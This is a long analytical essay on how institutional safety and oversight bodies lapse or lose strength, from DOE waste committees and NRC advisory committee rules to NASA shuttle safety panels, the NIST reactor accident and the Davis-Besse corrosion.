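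The programme had made little progress. DOE judged 14 of its 18 planned activities to be less than 25 per cent complete, meaning they had not yet reached the point of being approved, funded and just starting at the sites. Only 13 federal employees in the department spent most of their time on reducing waste. For 1994 DOE had asked for about $38 million in identifiable waste-minimisation funds, compared with a budget of more than $3 billion for handling stored and new waste.

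DOE's 1992 review of its sites found that waste reduction ranked below legally required work and immediate threats to safety, and that the people who generated waste did not have to account for the cost of disposing of it. The board's chair ran the office that paid for disposal and that produced about 77 per cent of the department's radioactive waste in 1992. The other offices on the board had much less to gain from cutting their waste.

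On 3 February 1998 the Department of Energy (DOE) cancelled the founding notice with immediate effect. *Cancellation of Directives* (1998) gives no reason and names no successor. It also cancelled seven other directives, including a policy against sexual harassment, so officials were probably clearing out old paperwork rather than making a decision about waste. With only two recorded meetings and the cancellation notice as evidence, it is impossible to tell whether the board was still meeting in 1998 or had lapsed as early as 1992.

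Waste-minimisation work continued without the committee. In 2000 and 2001 the sites' waste-minimisation coordinators discussed plans and guidance in conference calls, and the Department of Energy kept the minutes on its website. The department's 2004 description of its headquarters includes a permanent office that developed its pollution-prevention policy.

### Offices and annual reports

At Livermore, the head of the Environmental Protection Department chaired the Waste Minimization Steering Committee, which included a senior manager from every directorate and programme. The committee recommended policy and monitored progress. Its secretary led a waste-minimisation office with three full-time laboratory employees.

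One episode suggests that the office did more of the daily work than the committee. On 30 April 1992 the laboratory's director suspended a scheme for recycling white paper after hearing concerns at a briefing. The solid waste coordinator proposed three options, found the money and restarted the scheme in May. Livermore's account does not mention the committee.

The public record of such committees is thin. Livermore's description of its committee lists nine responsibilities for members but does not state how often they were supposed to meet, how often they did, or when they stopped. Some plans put an individual in charge instead. Martin Marietta Energy Systems' *Environmental Restoration Program Waste Minimization and Pollution Prevention Awareness Program Plan* (1991), which covered Oak Ridge in Tennessee and other sites, names a waste reduction manager on its opening pages.

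Los Alamos has a clearer record, and a permanent office is responsible for the work there. In 2004 a pollution prevention office measured the laboratory's progress using DOE-approved indicators. By 2016 an environmental stewardship group ran the programme and prepared an annual report for the New Mexico Environment Department, the state regulator, as the laboratory's hazardous waste permit required.

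The *2016 Los Alamos National Laboratory Hazardous Waste Minimization Report* (Salzman and English, 2016) had to cover eight subjects, including staff training, spending, obstacles to further reductions and a justification for the waste the laboratory still produced. It carries a certification for a laboratory manager and a DOE official to sign, with fines or imprisonment for knowingly false statements. The report is much harder to neglect than the executive board's quarterly memorandum, because the laboratory must submit it to an outside regulator regardless of who is secretary.

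An office can also acquire powers that an advisory committee lacks. Staff at Los Alamos had to end a waste-treatment study early because it was about to exceed its legal time limit. The plutonium division then changed its rules so that new activities in the building needed its waste management group's agreement, according to Balkey and Wieneke.

The certification covers the accuracy of the report, not the laboratory's success in cutting waste. In fiscal year 2016, Los Alamos shipped out larger amounts of hazardous waste and mixed low-level waste from its ordinary operations than the year before. It shipped no mixed transuranic waste, which contains both hazardous chemicals and elements such as plutonium. It could still have produced some and kept it in storage, and the rise in other shipments could have come from clearing out old stock.

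Waste totals can be as misleading as shipment figures. Between 1991 and 1992, DOE's low-level radioactive waste fell by 24 per cent, but its mixed low-level waste rose by 32 per cent and its total radioactive waste rose slightly. An official who reported only the low-level figure would have given the impression that DOE was succeeding. Salzman and English analyse each type of waste separately, which helps, but readers still have to ask why a figure changed and press for changes.

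When waste reduction becomes a reporting duty, a site can lose the meeting at which senior people question each other about waste and have to answer. For example, if one office's projects generate waste that another office pays to bury, the staff who write the annual report can list this as an obstacle every year, but they cannot move the cost from one budget to the other. The executive board brought together people who could have argued for that change, but there is little sign that they achieved it. DOE did change who paid in 1998, the year it cancelled the board's founding notice, but neither Balkey and Wieneke nor the notice connects the two events. The board may already have been doing very little by then.

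Los Alamos still had a management committee in 2016, but with a much wider remit. Its Environmental Senior Management Steering Committee set the year's environmental objectives, and shared the annual review of the pollution-prevention programme with the laboratory's director and an associate director. The objectives included work on polluted groundwater, storm water, climate change and the protection of cultural sites, so members had to divide their time between these subjects and waste reduction.

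### The citizens' committee at Los Alamos

Local residents could have asked some of the missing questions. The Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board has advised DOE on cleaning up Los Alamos since 1997, and it used to have a Waste Management Committee. The board's *Waste Management Committee 2016 Work Plan* (2016) assigned the committee to review the laboratory's waste policies and practices and make recommendations to DOE. The committee covered waste management in general, and its mission statement set no target for reducing waste volume.

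The Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's *Regular CAB Minutes* (2006) show that the committee was active enough in July 2006 for its chair, Donald Jordan, to have a place on the full board's agenda. Its later work plans suggest that it lost momentum. The board's *Waste Management Committee* web page dates the plans for the 2013 and 2014 fiscal years a few days before each year began on 1 October. The 2015 plan came seven weeks into the year, and members approved the 2016 plan on 9 March 2016, more than five months into the year. The page lists no plan for 2017.

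The Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's committees had been meeting together since at least March 2013, which made it harder to tell whether any one of them was still active. The board's *Waste Management Committee Roster* (2016) lists 11 board members on the committee as of 1 November 2016, with Angelica Gurulé as chair and Carlos Valdez as vice-chair. The last meeting on the committee's web page was a combined one on 22 February 2017.

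Around 2018 the board formed a Risk Evaluation and Management Committee, which took on some of the same subjects. According to the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's *Joint Committee Meeting Minutes* (2022), the committee's chair, Bob Hull, told the February meeting that it had done nothing of its own in 2021. It had met jointly with the Consent Order Committee, which tracked the clean-up agreement between DOE and the state. Hull was waiting for DOE to approve his membership. Gurulé was still on the board and attended the meeting, but the waste committee she had chaired was not among the three that reported.

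The risk committee's continuing priorities included how the laboratory classified, packaged, shipped and disposed of waste, but none concerned producing less of it. The Department of Energy's *Committees* page now lists Waste Management under "Past Committees", without a date. Most likely, the board let the committee lapse and passed part of its work to the risk committee. The NRC similarly merged its advisory committee on nuclear waste into its reactor committee, but by a formal decision.

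The successor did little better. As of May 2025, the latest committee agenda on the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board website was for a combined meeting in August 2023, although the site also listed a full-board agenda for January 2025.

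## Expiry dates, renewal, merger and abolition

The Department of Energy lists the Los Alamos waste committee as a past committee without giving a date, probably because nobody had to decide when it ended. Committees of that kind continue until someone abolishes them, while others end on a set date unless someone renews them. The difference matters most when everyone forgets about a committee, because the first kind then continues to exist only on paper, while the second ends on a known day.

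A committee's term can be as short as a year. The New Mexico legislature re-created its own committee for overseeing Los Alamos each year from 2002 to 2005, so legislators had to decide each time whether they still wanted it. Annual renewal protects well against committees that exist only on paper, but it suits a decades-long clean-up poorly because members cannot plan beyond the year.

Governments can also schedule reviews without setting an expiry date. In 2014 the British government reviewed two defence nuclear committees under a programme that examined public bodies every three years. A review makes officials ask whether they still need a committee, but the committee continues if they postpone the review.

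### A two-year life

American federal agencies follow stricter rules for their outside advisory committees, set by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The NRC applies the Act through Part 7 of its regulations. Under NRC's *§ 7.7 Termination, renewal, and rechartering of advisory committees* (2002), a committee ends two years after the agency establishes or renews it, unless the agency ends it sooner or renews it in time, or a law sets a different duration.

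NRC (2026) published a rewritten Part 7 on 11 August to match new government-wide rules. It was to take effect on 26 October unless the agency received significant adverse comments first. Both versions give committees a two-year life, but the new text sets out more fully what the agency must do to renew a committee.

Suppose the commission sets up a committee on ageing electrical cables on 1 March 2027, on its own authority, and wants to keep it beyond 1 March 2029. Under the NRC's 2026 text, the commission must state in writing that the committee is essential to the agency's business and that no other federal source can supply the same advice. The statement must also cover the committee's annual cost, list the agency's other advisory committees and, because this is a renewal, summarise what the committee has achieved and explain why it should continue.

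The commission then consults the Committee Management Secretariat, the government office responsible for advisory committees. The commission must publish a notice at least seven days before filing the new charter with one committee in each house of Congress, among other places. Amending the old charter does not start a new term.

This paperwork is a fairly good test of whether a committee has lapsed. The charter must include an estimate of how often the committee will meet, so a committee that planned eight meetings and held one would have little to put in the summary of its achievements. If nobody writes the summary, the committee ends. The commission can re-establish it later, but only by repeating the same steps.

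The weakness is that the people who receive the advice also decide whether to renew the committee. Members cannot renew it themselves, or even meet without a designated federal official, who approves or calls every meeting and can adjourn it in the public interest. An agency that no longer wants a critical committee can let it lapse, and then only has to report the date it ended.

The rule also leaves out many committees, including groups made up entirely of federal employees, groups that advise state or local officials and, in general, subcommittees that report only to a parent committee. It would not have covered the Department of Energy's executive board on waste, whose members were all officials, or the local emergency planning committees. With a two-year limit, the department would have had to decide in 1994 whether to keep its board, but the founding notice stayed in place until 1998.

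### Committees that Congress created

A committee required by statute has a stronger position, but it still needs a new charter every two years. If the NRC does not file one, the committee continues to exist but may not meet or act until the NRC does. The NRC cannot abolish the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which comes under this provision, but could in principle stop it from meeting or acting by not filing its charter.

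Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors, explains that the Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review certain applications for construction permits and operating licences. Suspending the committee would therefore be awkward in practice, because it would hold up new reactors, which the NRC is under orders to license faster. Required referrals, which keep British committees busy, also give the American committee some protection from its own agency.

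| Committee | If nobody acts | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC committee that the commission created | Ends after two years | The commission |
| NRC committee that Congress created | Exists but cannot meet once its charter runs out | Congress |
| New Mexico legislature's Los Alamos committee | Ends with the year | The legislature |
| Department of Energy's executive board on waste | Stays on the books | The department |

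### The annual review and the 2008 merger

The NRC must also review each of its advisory committees every year. Under NRC's *§ 7.16 Annual comprehensive review* (2002), the chairman considers whether a committee is carrying out its purposes, whether it should merge with another and whether it should end. The 2026 text gives the task to the full commission, which must also consider the committee's cost and whether the same advice is available elsewhere.

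The commission must end a committee it created if it concludes that the committee is no longer needed. The new text lists four grounds: the committee has met its objectives, its work has become obsolete, another federal body has taken over its main functions, or it costs too much for its benefit. If Congress or the president created the committee, the commission can only recommend that they end it.

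This difference made the 2008 merger possible without a vote in Congress. The commission itself had created the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste in 1988, so it could fold that committee into the reactor committee. Moving the reactor committee's statutory duties into the waste committee would have needed a change in the law. Merging two committees like these also allows for a single staff and prevents arguments over which committee should take a subject that concerns both.

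It also left the waste work less secure than the permanent reactor committee, because the law protects that work only if it falls within the committee's statutory duties. According to the NRC, those duties are to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. A disposal site is not a reactor, so if the NRC confines the committee to its statutory work, the committee will probably advise on the subjects it inherited in 2008 only when the commission asks.

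### Cutting the reactor committee back to its statute

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the committee cut back to its statutory minimum, which did not require abolishing it or letting it expire. The agency's own regulations had added many duties beyond those Congress required. These included reviews of licence renewals and safety research and, according to Gayed, reviews of applications to renew early site permits and design certifications.

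The committee narrowed its work before the regulations changed. In July 2026 it wrote to the NRC about a proposed overhaul of the rules on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. Following a flowchart in its own guidelines, it had reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy aspects" of five topics. The overhaul came from the same presidential order that directed the NRC to reduce the committee's work, so the order also gave the committee a large new subject to review.

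The rule of 17 November makes the narrower scope binding. It amends six parts of the NRC's regulations, mostly by deleting text. The committee will not review emergency preparedness beyond the site, physical security or the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Gayed also lists routine radiation protection and siting questions unrelated to safety among the exclusions. For factory-built reactors, the committee will review the design when the manufacturer applies for its licence, and later applications for particular sites will not reopen what that review settled. One of the amended parts is Part 53, the NRC's newest set of licensing rules, under which it has yet to receive an application.

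Some of these deletions are easy to defend, since specialists in reactor physics have no special competence in physical security and would learn little from reviewing an identical design at each new site. The deletion of licence renewals is harder to judge. Plants seeking renewal have already run for decades, so there may be little new in their design, but ageing is itself a safety problem, and a rule focused on novelty could miss it. The commission can still send the committee an unusual renewal, but only if someone first recognises it as unusual.

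The new minimum of seven members offers some protection, because the commission would have to amend its own regulation before it could shrink the committee below seven by leaving seats empty. The Vanguard USA reports that the committee had nine members over the past year and that the NRC expects no measurable saving from the new minimum. The committee could still lose two more members, which would leave it with fewer specialisms to draw on.

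### How the comment period works

The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes it considers non-controversial. The rule takes effect without a further decision unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The NRC publishes a proposed rule at the same time, so that it can use the same comments in an ordinary rulemaking if the direct final rule does not take effect.

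The NRC's August rule on advisory committees defines a significant adverse comment as one that gives a reason needing a substantive reply, shows that the rule would not work without a change, or leads the agency to make more than an editorial change to the rule. A letter saying only that the committee is important would probably not qualify, but one identifying an ageing problem that the committee had found during a past licence renewal, and that the staff had missed, would have a much better chance.

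A successful objection would not necessarily save the committee's old functions. The NRC would withdraw the direct final rule and answer the comments, but it could then issue much the same rule through the ordinary process. It may also withdraw only the disputed part. When it received 11 comments on an earlier direct final rule, it judged some of them, about the assessment of aircraft impacts, to be significant and adverse, and removed the instruction they concerned (NRC, 2026). Someone who objects only to the end of licence-renewal reviews might therefore save those reviews while the rest of the November rule takes effect on 1 February 2027.

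### The bill in Congress

The order and the rule can reduce the committee's work only as far as the statute allows. A bill in Congress, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, would reduce the work the statute requires. A House subcommittee considered a discussion draft of the bill on 9 June 2026, along with five other nuclear proposals, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation* (2026). Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced it on 9 July. Her office's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as ending the mandatory review of every reactor licence application.

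Five days later the bill came before the subcommittee again. Patteson (2026) reported Democrats' objections that day in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*. The subcommittee still approved the bill by voice vote, with Democrats linking their support for the nuclear bills to the NRC's independence, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Despite the July objections, the full committee voted unanimously in September to send it to the House floor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. House discusses new nuclear reactors, permitting reform bills*.

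The House passed the bill in the week of 9 November and sent it to the Senate (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills to Advance American Nuclear Energy*, the bill would let the reactor committee decline to review issues that do not merit its attention. It would also direct the reactor committee towards issues that relate directly to reactor design, matter for safety, are novel or noteworthy, and have not already come before it.

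The bill differs from the NRC's rule in an important way, because it would let the committee look at an application and decide for itself that nothing in it was worth a review. Under the rule, many subjects will not reach the committee unless the commission sends them. A committee that controls its own agenda can drop dull work and keep watch for surprises, whereas one that depends on the commission may review only the few large cases that everyone already knows about.

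As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would keep the committee. It amends the section of the Atomic Energy Act that creates the committee, but retains the establishing sentence and puts it under its own heading, "Establishment".

Bills also expire if they have not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and must then start again, as genathekernel (2026) points out in *Fuel, Financing, and Permits*. An earlier bill, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reform Act, seems to have ended that way. AIP's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reform Act* (2023) records its introduction in July 2023 and no later action. That was almost two years before the presidential order, so pressure to change the committee did not begin with the order.

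The new bill's provisions might become law by another route. On 1 December the House gave final approval to a large permitting bill and sent it to the president, according to the Times Leader's *House passes permitting overhaul; Meuser, Bresnahan vote yes*. The Senate's November working text of that bill had a nuclear title drawn from three House bills, one on licensing hearings and another on uranium enrichment. It is not certain that the third was the committee bill.

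### Pruning and permanence

People who want to cut back a committee usually argue that it costs money and repeats work. The cost of the reactor committee's deleted tasks is small. The NRC estimates that its November rule will save $16.1 million in total before discounting, or about $354,000 to $390,000 a year, depending on the discount rate. Gayed's article concentrates on licence renewals, but these take far less time than the research reviews. At 87.5 hours each, 85 renewals come to about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 hours for the research reviews.

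Gayed also argues that each extra review by the committee added months to a licensing decision. But 87.5 hours is roughly two weeks' work for one person, so the hours alone do not explain a delay of months. A short review can still delay a licence if it has to wait for a meeting, but in that case better scheduling might save as much time as ending the review.

Duplication is the more serious argument. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Diana Harshbarger's office, argues that Congress created the committee when nuclear power was largely untested and federal regulators had little technical capacity of their own. The NRC has since built a large expert staff, so the committee now reviews nearly every application in addition to a thorough review by others.

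Whether a second review is wasteful depends on how often the first one misses a serious flaw. Suppose the staff miss one in 1 out of 50 renewal applications, and the committee would catch half of those. Over 85 renewals, it would catch slightly less than one flaw. At $200 an hour for the committee's time, plus the NRC's estimate of $23,000 in travel for each renewal, the reviews would cost about $3.4 million, or $4 million for each flaw caught. If the staff miss a flaw in only 1 out of 1,000 applications, the cost rises to about $81 million for each flaw caught. The estimate of savings leaves out flaws, so it can't show whether the second review is wasteful.

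Even supporters of the cuts want the committee to survive. At the June hearing, Maria Korsnick, who heads the Nuclear Energy Institute, called it "a needed body". Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, recalled asking it for a second opinion when the commission was struggling with a technical issue. He had also taken part in a study, based on interviews with more than 35 former commissioners and senior staff, which concluded that the committee could work more efficiently without losing its independence. The bill's supporters selected and published these remarks in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*. The people interviewed for the study had received the safety committee's advice or worked beside it, and might value its advice most when they had asked for it.

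The main argument for permanence is that a committee only Congress can abolish is freer to give an agency advice it didn't ask for and may not welcome. A committee that must justify itself to the agency every two years has a reason to be agreeable, particularly in the months before renewal. Permanence also preserves knowledge, because an agency that closes a committee and regrets it has to find new members and wait for them to learn the subject.

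But permanence has a drawback, as the waste committees show. A committee that is hard to abolish may continue when it has little work left, and people may assume that someone is watching a hazard when nobody is. An expiry date is probably better for a committee with a narrow task that its members can finish, such as writing one site's waste reduction plan. If a committee reviews a continuing danger and may have to criticise the people who appoint it, it is better, on balance, to establish it by statute and have outsiders regularly review its work.

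A statute protects a committee best when it specifies the committee's work as well as requiring the committee to exist. The reactor committee is losing tasks required only by regulation but keeping the reviews that Congress required. If the bill becomes law and the committee no longer has to review every application, the NRC would also find it easier to manage without it, because a missing charter or a shortage of members would hold up fewer licences.

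## Committees weakened by quiet years or by ignored advice

The NRC is cutting back its reactor committee through a rule with a date and a public comment period, but NASA's safety staff shrank with much less notice in the early 1980s. NASA declared the shuttle operational after four test flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that several safety offices then lost people or were reorganised, apparently because of a belief that "routine" flights would need less safety work. The commission thought they needed more, because a faster flight schedule brought more hardware to prepare and more faults to track.

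### How success makes a committee look unnecessary

Managers are under pressure every week to launch, generate electricity or stay within budget, and a committee meeting takes ten of them away from that work. Nobody sees the accidents the committee prevents. Meanwhile, the people who remember the last accident retire, and their successors know the committee only as a calendar entry. When someone cancels a meeting or leaves a seat empty and nothing goes wrong, the reduced level of activity becomes the starting point for the next cut.

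Quiet years are poor evidence that a committee is unnecessary. If a plant has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year without a committee and a 1 per cent chance with a good one, its chance of ten quiet years is about 82 per cent without the committee and 90 per cent with it. A manager therefore learns almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the committee matters, even though it halves the yearly risk.

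The shuttle's record was just as easy to misread. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights between 1981 and early 2003. If every flight had carried that average risk, NASA would have had about a 65 per cent chance of completing the 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* accident, and a 21 per cent chance of completing the 87 between that accident and the loss of *Columbia*. The real risk varied from flight to flight, but neither run of successes could show that the shuttle was as safe as its managers believed.

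This theory fits the decline of NASA's safety offices better than the lapse of the shuttle crew safety panel. The panel lapsed before a shuttle flew, so a run of safe flights cannot have made it look unnecessary. Its charter covered only development and testing, and a board chaired by the project manager had to approve its recommendations. Success probably explains why NASA did not replace the panel better than it explains why the panel lapsed. In the commission's view, the shuttle programme had no focal point for flight safety after 1981.

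The remaining safety staff were spread thinly. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

In March 1983 NASA also stopped requiring the project offices to report most flight-safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. The safety director at Johnson, who submitted the change, later wrote that the old requirements had not been productive for the operational phase. About ten months after the managers gave up these reports, damage to the seals in the booster's field joints became common. NASA had found such damage on one of the first nine flights, but found it on more than half of the flights that followed.

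### The bodies NASA set up after *Challenger*

The commission recommended a new shuttle safety panel and a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created both, with changes.

NASA's 1987 progress report, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, describes the new Space Flight Safety Panel. Its members were an astronaut, a flight director from Johnson, a mission manager from Marshall and a test director from Kennedy, and the astronaut Bryan O'Connor chaired it. The panel met ten times in about the first half of 1987, far more often than the old panel had. Members visited several NASA centres, United Airlines and two Air Force units to compare their safety programmes.

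GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the panel differed from the commission's recommendation in two ways. It reported to the head of NASA's new safety office instead of the shuttle programme manager, which NASA said made it more independent. It also had no official member from the safety organisation, although someone from the safety office was attending until NASA could amend the rules. O'Connor's main job could also have limited the panel's independence, because as an assistant manager in the shuttle programme he answered to the managers whose work the panel examined.

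The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) leaves the panel out of its history of NASA's safety bodies. The board was investigating the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The omission suggests that the panel no longer played an important part, though it does not prove that the panel had lapsed.

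The headquarters safety office survived, but without the direct authority the commission had wanted. Safety staff at the NASA centres still relied on funding from the programmes they checked. Auditors criticised this in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced by 2003. One safety manager at Johnson held roles for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at the same time. Before each launch he was supposed to give headquarters an independent assessment of work that was partly his own.

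Another panel kept meeting but lost its independence. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, trace the history of the System Safety Review Panel, which NASA set up in 1981 to review new hazards and the reasons for treating old ones as resolved. At first its chair and members all came from safety organisations. Then the shuttle programme asked for some of its own people to advise the panel. After a few years these advisers became members, and later they began to lead it.

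By 2000 the shuttle programme office was responsible for the panel, one of the programme's staff chaired it, and the programme's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. A proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes was dropped after an uproar. The panel could now review only "out-of-family" events, meaning those outside the range that NASA expected or had seen before. NASA had seen foam come off the fuel tank for years and classed it as "in-family", so the panel did not review it.

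Each step could have seemed reasonable, since programme engineers knew the hardware and a panel with limited time might sensibly concentrate on unfamiliar problems. But a panel that skips familiar problems misses the hazards people have grown used to, and the change would not have been visible from the panel's calendar.

NASA was also cutting other checks, and its record helped justify the cuts. In 1995 the Kraft report called the shuttle a mature system, "about as safe as today's technology will provide", and recommended reducing the safety organisation. The next year NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including many safety duties, to a single contractor.

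O'Connor, who had become director of the shuttle programme, left in 1996. Days later he warned that moving control of the programme from headquarters back to Houston contradicted the reforms that followed *Challenger*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Shuttle Chief Sees Flight Safety Put in Jeopardy*. NASA's statutory Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was less worried, concluding in November 1996 that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

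Three years later, after several close calls, NASA appointed a separate team, which was more critical. It found that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same communication problems still present in 2003.

The board also found that the Mission Management Team, which handled problems during a flight, had partly lapsed. NASA's rules still required the team to meet every day of a mission, but over the years managers had decided that daily meetings were unnecessary, and the team did not meet every day during *Columbia*'s last flight.

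*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the accident's wider causes, blames the end of the Cold War as well as NASA's past success. The end of the Cold War deprived NASA of its strongest argument for more money. The shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, while the space station added schedule pressure. NASA would probably have cut some safety staff even with a worse record. The two causes are hard to separate, because a good record makes cuts look safe and a shortage of money gives managers a reason to believe they are. The board concluded that by the eve of the accident a silent safety programme and schedule pressure "had returned to NASA".

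By then O'Connor was back at NASA as its head of safety. In an interview for the *NASA at 50 Oral History Project*, O'Connor (2007) said that NASA had backed off some reviews before *Challenger* because "we didn't think that the risk required that kind of oversight". He thought NASA had had to learn the same lesson twice. He also noticed colleagues beginning to argue that the next spacecraft would be different because it used proven equipment.

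### The engineering groups required after Three Mile Island

After part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC introduced several new requirements. One, in 1980, was that each plant still applying for an operating licence have an independent safety engineering group of at least five full-time engineers. They worked at the plant but reported to a senior technical manager elsewhere in the company who was not responsible for producing power. Their main task was to look for ways to improve safety by studying the plant's operation and reports of trouble at other plants.

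This design was stronger than a committee in one respect, because its members had no other job. It dealt directly with the danger that an early warning from one plant would never reach the people running another. However, the requirement covered only new licences, so plants already running did not have to create a group.

The requirement usually became part of a plant's technical specifications. During the 1990s, when the NRC was also letting utilities move their review committees' rules into quality assurance plans, it granted licence amendments that let them remove the requirement. Utilities could then give the work to other departments.

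The timing fits the theory of fading attention, since more than a decade had passed without another accident like Three Mile Island. But the utilities also had a reasonable argument that a separate group could duplicate work, because by then they had other departments and an industry body that studied operating experience. To tell whether safety suffered, researchers would have to compare how quickly plants acted on warnings from elsewhere before and after they gave up their groups.

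### Advice at the NIST reactor

Managers and regulators can also fail to act on good advice from a committee that has kept its independence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has run a reactor in Maryland since 1967 that supplies neutrons for studying materials. An outside audit committee, the Safety Assessment Committee, reviews how the reactor operates.

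NIST's operators refuel the reactor about eight times a year, replacing and rearranging its 30 fuel elements over about 12 hours. Each element has to latch into place. In 2021 the operators could not see the latches, so they checked them by feel, with long tools and a written procedure. On 4 January they finished refuelling with one element unlatched. Over the following month, the cooling pumps knocked it out of position as they started and stopped.

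On 3 February the operators restarted the reactor. The misplaced element did not get enough cooling water, and at about half power it partly melted. Radiation monitors in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their skin or clothing, which staff removed before the workers went home that day. The dose outside the site was less than 0.5 per cent of the annual public limit, but the reactor did not get permission to restart until March 2023.

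The audit committee had warned about some of the underlying weaknesses for years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the committee's reports from 2015 to 2019 and counted at least four concerns about complacency or safety culture, and at least six about operator training and requalification. In 2017 the committee raised problems with shift staffing and suggested a more structured training programme. It had also noticed that the shift pattern made each crew do the same task in every operating cycle, and recommended rotating the work.

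In October 2019, about 15 months before the accident, the committee reported the kind of complacency that the theory of fading attention predicts, and recommended a regular survey of staff attitudes to safety. It described NIST as "fortunate" not to have had a recent major safety incident.

NRC inspectors who had read these reports wrote in 2016, 2017 and 2019 that NIST had responded to the findings and taken action as needed. NIST may well have answered individual points, but the weaknesses remained. NIST's own investigation later identified root causes much like the committee's criticisms, and an NRC official told the inspector general that NIST had had opportunities to fix them. In August 2022 the NRC, with NIST's agreement, ordered an assessment of the reactor's safety culture, similar in purpose to the survey the committee had recommended.

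Better training might have prevented the accident, but the inspector general did not list the latches among the concerns. The evidence of latch problems was in the refuelling logs. Between 2016 and 2020, operators recorded partly latched elements four times and used a special tool for such cases more than ten times. Records from 1981 to 2009 showed nine earlier unlatched elements. The written procedure also told operators to line up a tool with a mark that did not exist.

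The NRC's inspectors had reviewed both the logs and the procedure without reporting a problem. One official said they might have missed the comments about latches, and another agreed that the four hours allowed for inspecting fuel movements were enough for only a cursory look. The inspectors had not watched a latch check in the five years before the accident. The committee had noticed complacency, but nobody connected it to the technical warning in the logs.

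In the NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry*, staff found no gap in their programme. They explained that inspectors do not normally record a safety committee's findings unless the inspectors themselves see an actual or potential safety concern. Operators, not inspectors, are responsible for dealing with their committees' recommendations. Under NRC policy, inspectors should also avoid penalising an operator for finding and correcting its own problems.

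That policy exists for a good reason. If every blunt remark by an audit committee appeared in a public inspection report, managers might press the committee to write more gently. But the policy protects operators who find and correct their problems, and an inspector can tell whether they have corrected them only by following each recommendation to its outcome. An inspector could keep the committee's words out of the public report and still ask NIST when it changed the shift pattern. The NRC agreed to improve its guidance on checking such follow-up.

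### A review board that missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water there.

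The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a Company Nuclear Review Board to give senior managers a view of safety from outside the plant's daily operation. The board met during the years when the corrosion was growing, but did not catch it. Unlike NIST's committee, it gave managers no warning.

Workers had found boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns, and rusty particles had repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building. Plant staff treated these signs largely as maintenance problems. A board that depends on the plant's managers for its papers may receive such facts separately, each with a harmless explanation, or not at all.

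NASA's managers lost information in the same way during *Columbia*'s last flight. Engineers considerably shortened their briefing on the foam strike to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team then spent only three minutes on the subject. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that concerns often became shorter and simpler as they moved up the hierarchy.

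A review board can guard against this by asking to see some of the original evidence. At Davis-Besse, photographs of the lid and the maintenance record for the filters would have been more useful than another summary. Members cannot do this for every part of a plant, so they need to choose a few familiar, recurring faults and ask what would have to be true for each to be dangerous. Boards whose plants have been running well are the most likely to skip this exercise.

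### Do safety bodies revive only after accidents?

Many of the bodies described so far began or regained strength after a disaster. Congress created NASA's statutory panel after the Apollo 1 fire. After *Columbia*, NASA named new members who had never been its employees or contractors, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*. They served two-year terms for up to six years in total. The NRC's 2022 order required a new panel to monitor safety culture at the NIST reactor. But accident reports leave out bodies that improved for other reasons.

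| Body | What prompted it | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy's SUBSAFE programme | Loss of the submarine *Thresher*, 1963 | Still strong in 2003 |
| NASA's headquarters safety office | *Challenger*, 1986 | Survived, without direct authority |
| Independent nuclear engineering groups | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Utilities began dropping the requirement in the 1990s |
| US Navy's Naval Reactors | The Navy's first nuclear-powered ship | No reactor accident by 2003 |
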